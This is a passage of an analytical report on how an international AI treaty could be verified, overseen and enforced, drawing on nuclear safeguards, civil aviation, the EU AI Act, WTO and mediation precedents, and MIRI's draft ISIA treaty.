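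Undeclared chips are much harder to find. The research group Epoch AI used public sources to look for the world's largest AI data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it located facilities holding 15 per cent of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. Governments could do better by demanding sales records and building permits. Even so, the owners of hundreds of thousands of chips, possibly millions, are unknown.

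Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. They may miss smaller ones, because these look more like ordinary buildings and there are far more buildings of that size to check. If better training methods let developers build dangerous models with fewer chips, the detection of hidden sites will be the first part of the verification system to fail.

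Research is even harder to verify than training. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a study which found that researchers used less computing power than eight H100 chips provide to develop about half of the new methods behind two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. A treaty that restricted research as well as training would therefore have to rely mostly on people.

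Scher lists 28 possible fact-finding methods, including resident auditors, rewards for whistleblowers and interviews. The United States has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Its financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Interviews are practical because perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, but they will become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research.

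Inspectors may be unable to establish some facts even with full access. They can watch a company delete a model's weights from a server, but they cannot prove that no copy exists elsewhere. They also cannot tell from the amount of computation used to train a model whether it is dangerous.

### Access and secrets

Companies have good reason to fear that inspections could leak their models' weights, and governments worry about military secrets. Nuclear inspectors deal with similar concerns through managed access, which lets a state hide sensitive things while inspectors do their work. Under the United States' arrangement with the IAEA, staff at a site may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to parts of it. The IAEA must also protect any industrial secrets it learns.

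These measures transfer only partly to AI. Inspectors lose little when a computer in a uranium plant is covered, but in a data centre they have come to examine the computers. Scher suggests having an AI system read a company's code and report only possible violations, so that human inspectors never see the rest. The company would have to trust the system not to leak its secrets, and the inspectors would have to trust that nobody had manipulated the system. Any checks on the weights could take place on the company's premises, so that no copy left the building.

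Military sites are a harder problem, and nuclear safeguards offer a discouraging precedent. The United States may exclude any activity that it alone judges to be directly significant for its national security. The protocols that Russia and China accepted do not let inspectors enter any facility. These exemptions do limited damage to nuclear safeguards, whose main purpose is to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The same exemptions would remove much of the value of an AI treaty, because the United States and China are the countries whose training runs matter most.

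A compromise might let inspectors count the chips at a military site and measure its power use without seeing what the chips were running. This would show how much training the site could do, but not whether it had broken a limit. If a government refused even that, other states would have to rely on satellites and their own intelligence services.

### Keeping the finding separate from the sanction

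Governments that want to punish a rival are poor judges of the evidence against it. By early 2003, UN inspectors in Iraq had found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no revived nuclear programme. The United States and Britain trusted their own intelligence instead and invaded. Later searches found no stockpiles either. An AI regulator would face similar pressure if a powerful member wanted a reason to cut off a competitor's chip supply.

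The IAEA partly separates fact-finding from judging compliance. Inspectors report what they find, and the board decides whether a state has broken its agreement. Iran said the board's September vote would further politicise the agency, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). That accusation would be much harder to answer if the four governments that proposed the resolution, one of which had bombed Iranian sites, had also written the inspectors' report.

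Formal separation is not enough if the head of the inspectorate needs favours from powerful members. In November 2026 Grossi, the head of the IAEA, called the inspection terms in a planned nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia "very satisfactory", although they allow snap inspections only at declared sites. He was also a candidate for UN secretary-general, and The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* notes that he needs the support or acquiescence of the Security Council's permanent members, including the United States. There is no evidence that his candidacy influenced his assessment, but it gives critics a reason to doubt that assessment. An AI treaty could limit the chief inspector to a single term and bar them from seeking another international post for several years afterwards.

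The inspectorate would also need its own budget and the right to open an investigation without a vote, so that members could not block an inquiry before it began. The governments that decide on sanctions could decline to act on a finding, but they should not be able to rewrite it or keep it secret. The accused state should be able to reply before publication, and the report should include any serious disagreement among the investigators, so that the disagreement does not first become public through a leak, as it did after the Douma investigation.

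## Oversight: dividing supervision between an international body and national regulators

Oversight means continuing supervision of whether states or companies meet agreed rules, with the power to require changes. It is needed because an inspector's report does not by itself make a company change anything. States would have to decide how much oversight to give an international body and how much to leave to their own regulators.

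### Five oversight tasks

Overseers set standards, license developers, monitor them and order corrections. Someone must also review these decisions when a company objects. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) also suggests that an international body could help states apply its standards and control inputs such as chips.

The case for an international body is strongest for setting standards. If each state set its own, developers could move to the most lenient state, and a company that sold worldwide would have to pass dozens of different tests. International standards would be hard to keep up to date, however. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²³ in two years and fall below a threshold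 of 10²⁴. A treaty should therefore let a technical council change such thresholds by vote, without a new round of ratification.

The council would also need technical expertise. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, point out that most of it is held by a small number of companies, and that the right threshold may depend on how efficient those companies' secret methods are. They suggest that the body could sometimes consider a state's recommended standard without being told the technical reasons for it. This would protect secrets, but neither China nor the United States is likely to accept a limit purely on the other's advice.

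National regulators are better suited to licensing than an international body is. They can already demand documents, visit sites and take companies to court, and companies would not have to show their methods to officials from rival states. Trager and colleagues propose separate licences for large models, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre could not rent chips to an unlicensed developer, which would make it hard to train a large model without permission.

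Monitoring needs both levels. A national regulator can follow a company from day to day, but may be lenient with one that its government regards as a national asset. An international body can check whether the regulator is doing its job. It could also monitor companies directly at a state's request, which would help states that lack specialists, and other governments might trust its findings more. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared the agency's inspections to those of an elevator company, since people would have less faith in an elevator that only the building's owner had inspected.

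Orders to pause training or withdraw a model should normally come from the national regulator, because national courts and police can enforce them. But a government that is sheltering a company will not give such an order, so under complementarity the international body would need a reserve power to order a short pause itself.

Companies should be able to challenge any of these decisions before judges who took no part in them. National courts can review a national regulator's decisions but usually cannot review those of an international body, so the treaty would have to create a tribunal to hear challenges to the international body's decisions.

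In civil aviation, an international body supervises states, which supervise companies. Trager and colleagues want to copy this for AI. The European Union's AI Act instead lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, directly supervise the developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

| Task | Civil aviation | The 2023 proposal for AI | EU AI Act, for general-purpose models |
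|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | International body | International body | EU lawmakers and the Commission |
| Licensing | States | States | No licence needed |
| Monitoring companies | States, under international audit | States, under international audit; the international body if a state asks | The Commission |
| Ordering corrections | States | States | The Commission |
| Reviewing decisions | National courts | Left to national law | The EU's Court of Justice |

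### Supervising states: civil aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets minimum standards for matters such as pilot training and aircraft maintenance. Its council of 36 states adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of all members object. National regulators, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, license pilots and ground airlines, which ICAO does not do.

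Article 38 of the Chicago Convention requires a state that departs from a standard to notify ICAO immediately, or within 60 days if ICAO has amended the standard and the state has not adopted the change. ICAO then informs the other members, which may refuse entry to aircraft and crews that do not meet the minimum standards.

This right to differ would be more dangerous in an AI treaty. A substandard airliner has to fly to another country before it endangers people there, and that country can turn it away. People abroad can use a model as soon as its developer puts it online, and thieves can copy it even if the developer never releases it. An AI treaty could let states differ on paperwork, but it should not let them differ on limits on training.

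For about its first fifty years, ICAO relied largely on states' own assurances that they met its standards. The FAA began assessing foreign regulators itself in 1992, and ICAO introduced mandatory safety audits in 1999. According to Trager and colleagues, the auditors examine a state's aviation laws, its licensing and its ability to resolve safety problems, and ICAO publishes how well each state complies. If the FAA finds that a country's regulator does not meet ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. Even a well-run airline can be barred because its regulator falls short, which gives airlines a reason to press for better regulation at home.

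ICAO also helps states that do badly in audits. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States helped ICAO staff train people there.

Trager and colleagues report that the number of aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft and navigation must explain much of this. Still, the record suggests that an industry can become very safe even if the international body has no power over companies.

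### Certifying states for AI

Trager and colleagues propose applying the aviation model to AI through a new International AI Organization. It would certify states whose laws met its standards and whose regulators enforced those laws. Members would restrict trade with uncertified states in AI products and chips.

A state could pass a model AI law without making any developer more careful, so the organisation would have to check results as well as legislation. The Financial Action Task Force checks both when it evaluates states' measures against money laundering. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, but it is hard to tell whether criminals launder less money as a result.

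Certification is attractive mainly because it protects secrets. National agencies would act as a "firewall", so the international body would learn little about a developer's methods. But the firewall would weaken the audits. Suppose the American regulator approves a model after testing whether it can help people build biological weapons. An auditor who is not allowed to see the model or the detailed results can confirm that the regulator has a testing procedure, but not that it tested this model properly. The auditor could read a sample of case files on the regulator's premises, though this would restore some of the risk of leaks.

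There are also far fewer frontier AI developers than airlines. Auditors can judge an aviation regulator that oversees dozens of airlines by its long record of inspections and incidents. An AI regulator might oversee only three or four frontier developers, and its first serious mistake could be a catastrophe. Certification is therefore better suited to raising the general quality of regulation than to catching a government that protects one favoured company.

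### Supervising companies directly: the EU AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is the nearest working example of AI supervision by a body above the state. The Union's 27 member states already had a common market and common courts, which a new global regulator would lack.

Developers can train or sell a general-purpose model in the EU without permission, but they must document it. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The developer must then also test it for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. Only the Commission supervises these duties, through its AI Office.

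Supervision is more complicated for AI systems, meaning the products that companies build on models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, revised the rules for supervising them in July 2026. The AI Office now has sole authority over most systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model. It also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines. For example, the AI Office is responsible for a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model, while a national authority is responsible for a recruitment tool that an unrelated company builds on the same model. National authorities also keep some fields with specialised supervision, such as medical devices and critical infrastructure, even if one company made both the model and the system.

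A national authority that suspects a violation in a system the AI Office supervises can ask the office to act. The office has up to four months to say whether it will, which is a long time if the system is dangerous.

The European Commission can act faster against the provider of a general-purpose model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to order urgent measures before opening a case, including keeping the model off the market, if there is initial evidence of a violation and an urgent risk of serious damage. The Commission's evaluators can also demand the model's weights, its source code and the same access as the company's own employees. They can require the company to turn off its logging so that it cannot see what they are testing.

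The Act covers companies that place models or systems on the EU market, even if they are based elsewhere (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). However, the AI Office's inspectors may enter only premises inside the EU, so they could not visit a data centre in Texas without permission. The Act would generally not cover a model that a company never offered in Europe.

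The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models at 3 per cent of global annual turnover, or €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion. The highest fines under the Act, for prohibited uses of AI, reach 7 per cent, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *What Are the Risks in Case of Non-Compliance* (2024). The Omnibus added daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for companies that obstruct the AI Office's supervision of their systems. For the same company, that would be up to about €6.8 million a day. A developer might accept even these sums if it expected a model to earn far more, so losing access to the European market is probably the stronger threat.

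The Act takes effect in stages, some of which the Omnibus postponed.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on particular uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
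| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit assessment (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

The European Union blamed the delays on late technical standards and on member states that were slow to set up their authorities. The rules for general-purpose models, which depend much less on national authorities, kept their original dates. This is a point in favour of direct supervision, but the Commission has been able to fine model providers for only four months, which is too short to judge how well it uses that power.

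Neither design covers military AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the EU excludes systems sold exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and that similar exclusions recur in the countries it covers. Governments often regulate these systems through unpublished documents, so outsiders cannot tell whether a state has strict rules for military AI or none.

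### When regulators overlap

Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expect several overlapping bodies to govern AI, with none in charge of the others. They think this would let small groups of countries act without waiting for a global treaty. But they warn that it could also leave gaps, duplicate work, and let governments choose whichever body suits them.

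National regulators can overlap in the same way within a single treaty. Suppose all four countries in the earlier example have joined. The company comes from C, trains its model in A, stores it in B and has customers in D, and all four regulators want to examine the model.

Under mutual recognition, D would accept a licence from C as long as C met the treaty's minimum standards. The Chicago Convention has such a rule for pilots' licences and aircraft certificates, and Trager and colleagues cite a Chinese law that applies it. Mutual recognition saves a lot of work, but it spreads one regulator's mistakes to other countries. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and other countries largely relied on its judgment. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the model the day after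 the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later. An AI treaty should let D suspend its recognition of C's licence if D has evidence of danger.

The treaty could instead name a lead regulator to handle the case for everyone. EU data protection law gives this role to the regulator in the country where a company has its main European office. For many American technology companies that country is Ireland, whose regulator has faced years of criticism for being slow and lenient. But the other regulators can overrule the lead regulator. In 2023 the Irish regulator did not plan to fine Meta for sending Europeans' data to the United States. The European Data Protection Board, which represents all the national regulators, told the Irish regulator to impose a fine, and it fined Meta €1.2 billion.

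Under the AI Act, the Commission's authority over general-purpose models displaces that of national regulators, an arrangement known as primacy. This avoids most disputes about who is responsible, but few governments would trust a global body with that much authority.

A combination would probably work best for frontier AI. A's regulator would lead on the training run, because it can reach the data centre, and C's would lead on the company's licence. The regulators in B and D would recognise those decisions unless they had evidence of danger. The international body would take precedence over national regulators only on whether a licence met the treaty's minimum, and would have a short deadline for deciding.

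### Accountability of the overseer

An AI regulator has to rely on the companies it supervises, because they know the most about the technology. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) argues that national and international rules should build on industry standards, partly because private companies are pioneering AI. That is reasonable, but Microsoft would be one of the supervised companies. Two of Trager's eleven co-authors on the certification proposal worked at Microsoft.

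The European Commission has a partial safeguard against this kind of influence. When it appoints outside experts to evaluate a model, it must consider their contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. A year is short, but a much longer period might exclude most qualified experts. A regulator that wanted to be stricter would have to train its own specialists and pay them well enough to stay.

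Funding can also compromise a regulator. A regulator has to keep its largest donors happy if it depends on voluntary contributions, and it has a motive to find violations if it keeps the fines it imposes. The AI Office's fines go into the EU's general budget, though the Office can recover the costs of its supervision from companies that break the rules. A global regulator could do the same and fund the rest of its budget with fixed contributions from its members.

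States with frontier developers will want more influence over the regulator than other states, and might stay out without it. The IAEA reserves seats on its board for the ten members with the most advanced nuclear technology. This works partly because the nuclear powers all want to keep other states from getting nuclear weapons. The leading AI states are rivals, so if each had a veto, the regulator might never act against any of them. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainably produced wood, divides its votes equally among environmental, social and economic members so that industry cannot outvote the rest.

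Whatever voting rule the founders choose may last a long time. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, warns that institutions are hard to change once they exist. She adds that a body set up to coordinate its members tends to amplify their shared interests, possibly at the expense of countries outside it.

Companies under investigation in the EU have fairly strong rights. The Commission must give the provider of a general-purpose model at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. It must also provide the documents it relies on, although some of the confidential material is open only to outside lawyers and experts. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

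International bodies rarely offer as much protection. In 2008 the same court struck down EU measures that froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on a UN sanctions list, because he had no fair chance to contest the accusations. The following year, the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list. If an AI regulator offered no fair appeal, national courts might also refuse to enforce its orders.

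Obtaining compensation from the regulator would be even harder, because international organisations usually have immunity from national courts. In 2010 UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, where it killed about 10,000 people, but American courts dismissed the victims' lawsuit because the UN was immune. Without immunity, however, a hostile government could use its own courts to harass inspectors.

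An AI developer would worry most about a leak. The Chemical Weapons Convention expressly exempts the OPCW from liability if its staff breach confidentiality. Under a similar clause, a company could lose a model worth billions through an inspector's carelessness and receive no compensation. The EU's courts, by contrast, can order EU institutions to pay for damage they cause. An AI treaty could keep the regulator immune from national courts but let companies bring claims before a special tribunal. A fund financed by the member states could pay any damages.

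## Mediation and the settlement of disputes between states

A tribunal could award a company compensation for a leaked model, but many disputes under an AI treaty would be between governments, which are reluctant to let judges rule on their security. In mediation, a third party helps them reach a settlement, which they remain free to refuse. Teresa Cheng, who heads the International Organization for Mediation (IOMed) in Hong Kong, said in Xinhua's *IOMed eyes inclusive global mediation ecosystem* (2026) that its primary aim is "not to determine who is right or wrong". Mediation is therefore a poor way to establish whether a company exceeded a training limit, but it lets a state outside the treaty talk to the members without accepting the regulator's authority.

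### From consultation to adjudication

Article 33 of the UN Charter requires states to seek a peaceful solution to any dispute that could endanger international peace, but lets them choose the method. The main methods differ in how much control the parties give up.

| Procedure | What the third party does | Who controls the outcome | Does the result bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | There is none; the governments talk directly | The parties | Only if they sign an agreement |
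| Good offices | Brings the parties together and carries messages | The parties | Only if they sign an agreement |
| Mediation | Joins the talks and suggests terms | The parties | Only if they sign an agreement |
| Conciliation | Studies the facts and the law, then recommends terms in a report | The parties, under some pressure from the report | Only if they accept the terms |
| Arbitration | Decides the case; the parties usually help choose the arbitrators | The arbitrators | Yes |
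| Adjudication | Decides the case as a standing court | The judges | Yes |

A treaty can require a state to take part in a procedure without requiring it to accept the result. In 2016 Timor-Leste used the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea to bring Australia before a conciliation commission over their maritime boundary. Australia objected but had to take part, and the two governments signed a boundary treaty in March 2018.

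Many treaties begin with consultation and let a state move to a binding procedure if the talks fail. The World Trade Organization's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) describes a recent example. Brazil and the United States consulted in September over American tariffs but did not resolve the dispute, and in November Brazil asked for a panel to rule on the tariffs. The United States objected, which under the organisation's rules can delay a panel but not prevent one.

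### Which procedure for which dispute

An AI treaty would produce at least five sorts of dispute, and no single procedure suits them all.

| Dispute | Start with | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| An ambiguous training run | Confidential consultation between experts | Conciliation |
| A refused inspection | Mediation over the terms of access, for a few days | A binding order from a tribunal |
| Leaked secrets | Mediation over who may inspect in future | Arbitration over compensation |
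| Harm across a border | Conciliation | Arbitration |
| A contested sanction | Adjudication | Appeal to different judges |

Suppose the treaty's limit is 10²⁴ FLOP. A laboratory in Country C trains a model with 7 × 10²³ FLOP and six months later trains the same model further with another 5 × 10²³. Country D adds the two figures and concludes that the total, 1.2 × 10²⁴, violates the treaty, while Country C counts two separate training runs, each within the limit. Both countries may be sincere, so their experts should first discuss the matter in private, where neither government has to defend its position publicly. If the experts still disagree, conciliators could recommend an interpretation for all members to adopt.

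A government that refuses an inspection may be hiding a violation or may fear that inspectors will expose its secrets. A mediator could suggest inspectors from countries without frontier AI developers, or a visit that starts with counting chips. The talks should cover only how the inspection takes place, because a state that could bargain over whether it takes place would have a veto. They should also be short, because training records are easy to delete.

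After secrets leak, a government may want a particular inspector replaced, which a mediator can arrange quickly. Compensation is harder to agree on, because somebody must decide who was at fault and what the secrets were worth. Arbitrators can decide both questions in private, and their decision is binding.

Harm across a border also calls for compensation, but the parties may first need help finding the cause. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a Canadian smelter damaged farms and forests in the American state of Washington. A joint commission of the two countries recommended a payment, but the dispute continued, so the governments turned to arbitration. The arbitrators awarded further damages and in 1941 set rules for the smelter's emissions. If a model from C disabled hospitals in D, arbitrators could also award damages and set conditions for running the model.

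A state that contests a sanction needs a binding decision from someone other than the body that imposed it. Mediation would be unfair here because only powerful states could bargain their penalties down.

### Private commissions in arms control

The United States and the Soviet Union used consultation to deal with suspected violations of their arms treaties. In 1972 they set up the Standing Consultative Commission, where their delegations met in private at least twice a year, usually in Geneva. American delegates complained that the Soviet Union seemed to be testing an air-defence radar against missiles, which their missile defence treaty banned. The activity stopped soon afterwards. Soviet delegates complained about shelters that hid American missile silos from satellites, and the United States eventually made the shelters smaller.

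The commission was less effective when a violation was large and deliberate. In 1983 the United States discovered a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the same treaty did not permit one. The Soviet Union maintained through years of discussion that the radar was for tracking objects in space. It admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar only in 1989, after relations with the United States had improved.

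A commission also works only if both sides attend. In 2022, a similar commission under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, was due to discuss Russia's refusal to readmit inspectors. Russia postponed the meeting and suspended its participation in the treaty a few months later.

An AI treaty could use a commission like the American-Soviet one to deal with ambiguous training runs, but its members would know less about each other's activities. American and Soviet delegates could check many promises by satellite. An AI commission would have to work from inspectors' findings, because satellites cannot show how many operations a model's training took.

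### A trade court without judges

A weakness of binding procedures is that a member state may be able to disable them. The WTO's Appellate Body used to hear appeals against panel rulings on trade disputes. Appointments to its seven seats required consensus, so the United States could block them as terms ran out. Since December 2019, too few seats have been filled for the body to hear an appeal.

Under WTO rules, a panel's ruling does not take effect while an appeal is pending. A losing state can therefore block a ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no judges. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void". *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, a survey by Japan's trade ministry (METI), counts 26 such cases by March 2025, only two of which had ended in an agreement. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) reports that the United States used such an appeal to block a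 panel's ruling of 30 January 2026 against American tax credits that favour domestically made products.

The United States says the WTO's Appellate Body created obligations that WTO members had never accepted. At the WTO's October 2026 meeting, the United States recalled 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Other members have negotiated over reforms to address some of its complaints, but 132 of them also want to fill the Appellate Body's vacancies now. Their proposal to do so failed for the 102nd time on 24 November.

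METI found that requests for WTO consultations fell from 105 in 2015–2019 to 38 in 2020–2024, while the number of disputes that ended by agreement, withdrawal or lapse rose from 11 to 20. Some complainants may have settled for less because they could no longer count on a final ruling, so the increase may not mean that negotiation is working better. Some governments have also tried less formal help. According to METI, the parties to a dispute over Thailand's treatment of cigarettes, which was already on appeal when the Appellate Body stopped working, held consultations with the chair of the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body, the members' committee that oversees disputes.

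Other WTO members have built a partial replacement, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, which since April 2020 has let participants send appeals to arbitrators. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists 34 participants, counting the European Union as one. They include China but not the United States. By March 2025 the parties to 13 cases had agreed to use the arrangement or its procedures. Only two cases had reached an arbitrators' award, and five had ended by settlement or in similar ways. In some cases the parties were probably more willing to settle because the loser could not block a ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases.

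An AI treaty could avoid the WTO's problem by letting a majority appoint judges when consensus fails, or by keeping judges in office until their successors take over. That would stop one government from closing the tribunal, though a government that strongly objected to its rulings could still leave the treaty.

### When a state refuses to appear

In January 2013 the Philippines began arbitration against China over the South China Sea under the Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both had joined. China refused to take part, but the convention allows arbitration to proceed when a party is absent. In July 2016 the arbitrators ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the sea. They also found that China had unlawfully kept Filipino fishermen away from Scarborough Shoal. China called the ruling null and void, and the arbitrators had no means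 of enforcing it.

Later that year a new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, put the ruling aside and visited Beijing, and China let the fishermen return to the shoal. Talks had briefly secured the access that the arbitrators could not, but it depended on China's goodwill, and Chinese ships have since driven Filipino boats away again. The ruling still gives the Philippines a legal position that other governments cite when they support it.

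China does accept binding decisions in trade, through the interim arrangement. But both China and the United States would probably see a limit on AI training as more like a question of security than one of tariffs. Drafters might therefore find it easier to persuade them to accept arbitration over leaks and compensation than over military data centres.

Mediation has sometimes worked after a state rejected a binding decision. In 1978 Argentina refused to accept an arbitration award that gave Chile three islands in the Beagle Channel, and the two countries came close to war. Pope John Paul II sent a mediator. Under the treaty that Argentina and Chile signed in 1984, Chile kept the islands and Argentina got a better maritime boundary than it had feared. Both sides could present the outcome as a success, but the process took six years.

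### The mediation organisation in Hong Kong

China led the creation of IOMed, an intergovernmental organisation for mediation. Its founding convention entered into force on 29 August 2025, after China, Nicaragua and Venezuela ratified it, according to IOMed's *The Convention on the Establishment of the International Organization for Mediation* (2025). The organisation opened that October. IOMed's *Basic Documents* listed 19 contracting states in late November 2026. According to Xinhua's *China expects more countries to join IOMed on its first anniversary* (2026), China's foreign ministry counts 48 members, but this figure includes states that have signed without ratifying. The United States and the members of the European Union have not signed.

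Cheng says IOMed handled several cases in its first year, and the foreign ministry describes the successful ones as commercial. In the best-known case, a Chinese company and a Singaporean one settled a shipping dispute after one day of mediation. The Standard's *HK mediation body sets sights on space economy* (2026) notes that Singapore has not joined IOMed, but that companies from non-members can use the service if both sides agree. IOMed has not announced a mediation between two states, and there is no evidence yet of how well it would handle an accusation against a government.

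The International Organization for Mediation (IOMed) lets states exclude disputes from mediation, and several have done so. China will not submit its WTO disputes. Venezuela and Cuba have excluded disputes about territorial sovereignty, and Myanmar has excluded any dispute it considers inappropriate. A state can still agree to mediate a case it has excluded, but nobody can force it to. If an AI treaty allowed similar exclusions, governments would probably exclude national security first.

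IOMed's *Scope of Cases* also excludes disputes between states that involve a third state, unless the third state consents. By withholding consent, A could therefore stop C and D from using IOMed to settle their dispute over the model trained in A. An AI treaty should let C and D settle what each owes the other, as long as the settlement places no duty on A.

Cheng could reveal little about the shipping case because the talks were confidential and "without prejudice", meaning that neither side may later use the other's offers as evidence. A mediator in an AI dispute would need to give the same assurance, but states would find it hard to believe if the mediator also worked as an inspector or helped decide on sanctions. The regulator could keep a separate list of mediators or send the parties to an outside body. Confidentiality should cover only what the parties say in the talks. Otherwise,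 a state could hide its training records by handing them to the mediator.

### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China have begun with direct consultation. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. They planned the next exchange for November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" while China's State Council calls it AI.

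The September announcements did not explain how the channel would work. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it, or what each side would have to tell the other. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Huxiu, 2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, describes the channel as still a concept and says that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads on the American side, but that China had not named a counterpart for the channel.

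Huxiu also retells a CNN report that in spring 2026 an AI chatbot used by an American military analyst wrongly identified a Chinese cargo ship as carrying nuclear weapon parts to Iran. Forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst noticed the mistake. If the boarding had gone ahead, a quick explanation through such a channel could have mattered a great deal. CNN relied on four sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment. Neither government has said that the incident led to the channel.

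A communication channel between governments is only useful if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two countries need "a habit of talking" before a crisis. Regular meetings would at least let officials agree on what counts as an incident and whom to call. But the September announcements don't require either country to report a training run or let a third party help settle a disagreement.

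### Buying time

Critics object that mediation rewards a violator by giving it time to finish. This is a serious problem for AI because ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would complete about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP during sixty days of talks, roughly fifty times the limit in the ISIA draft. Iran used negotiations in this way. Its chief nuclear negotiator, Hassan Rouhani, later said that Iran was installing equipment at a uranium conversion plant in Isfahan while he was talking to European governments in 2003 and 2004.

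Supporters reply that talks keep a state inside the treaty, where inspectors can still reach it. North Korea's history gives both sides some support. In March 1993, after the IAEA demanded access to two suspected nuclear waste sites, North Korea announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Talks with the United States led it to suspend its withdrawal, and under a 1994 agreement it froze its plutonium production, with inspectors present, for about eight years. During that time it also secretly worked on enriching uranium. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

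The eight-year halt in plutonium production was worthwhile, even though the talks did not end the programme. Mediation under an AI treaty could achieve more if the suspected site had to stop the disputed training as soon as talks began. Delay would then hurt the suspect more than its accuser. The treaty would also need firm deadlines, as the ISIA draft has, after which the case would go to a body that could decide it. To discourage governments from using accusations to slow down a rival, the treaty could require credible evidence before any pause and compensation for accusations made in bad faith.

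The regulator could not order a state outside the treaty to keep a disputed data centre idle during talks. Members would have to offer that state something it wanted, such as access to chips, on condition that the data centre stayed idle and that inspectors could confirm it.

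## One suspected violation followed through a draft treaty

The ISIA draft sets firm deadlines, so an invented case can show how long it would take to get inspectors into a suspected site. The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the draft for a future in which world leaders already see superintelligence as an urgent danger. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* says in its commentary that the drafters lack legal expertise, and an accompanying page says they "possibly made some foolish mistakes", so some of the gaps in the draft are probably oversights.

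### The agency and its limits

The International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) would have three organs, modelled on those of the OPCW. All members sit in the Conference of the Parties, which meets at least once a year, sets overall policy and adopts the budget. The Executive Council has 15 seats. Five belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the Conference fills the other ten by electing states from across the world's regions for two-year terms. The Technical Secretariat, under a Director-General, employs the inspectors and analysts.

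The draft sorts training runs by the computation they use.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The state reports the run before it starts, and the agency may monitor or pause it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless two thirds of the Council approve an exception |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned, with the same exception |

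These limits are strict. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025.

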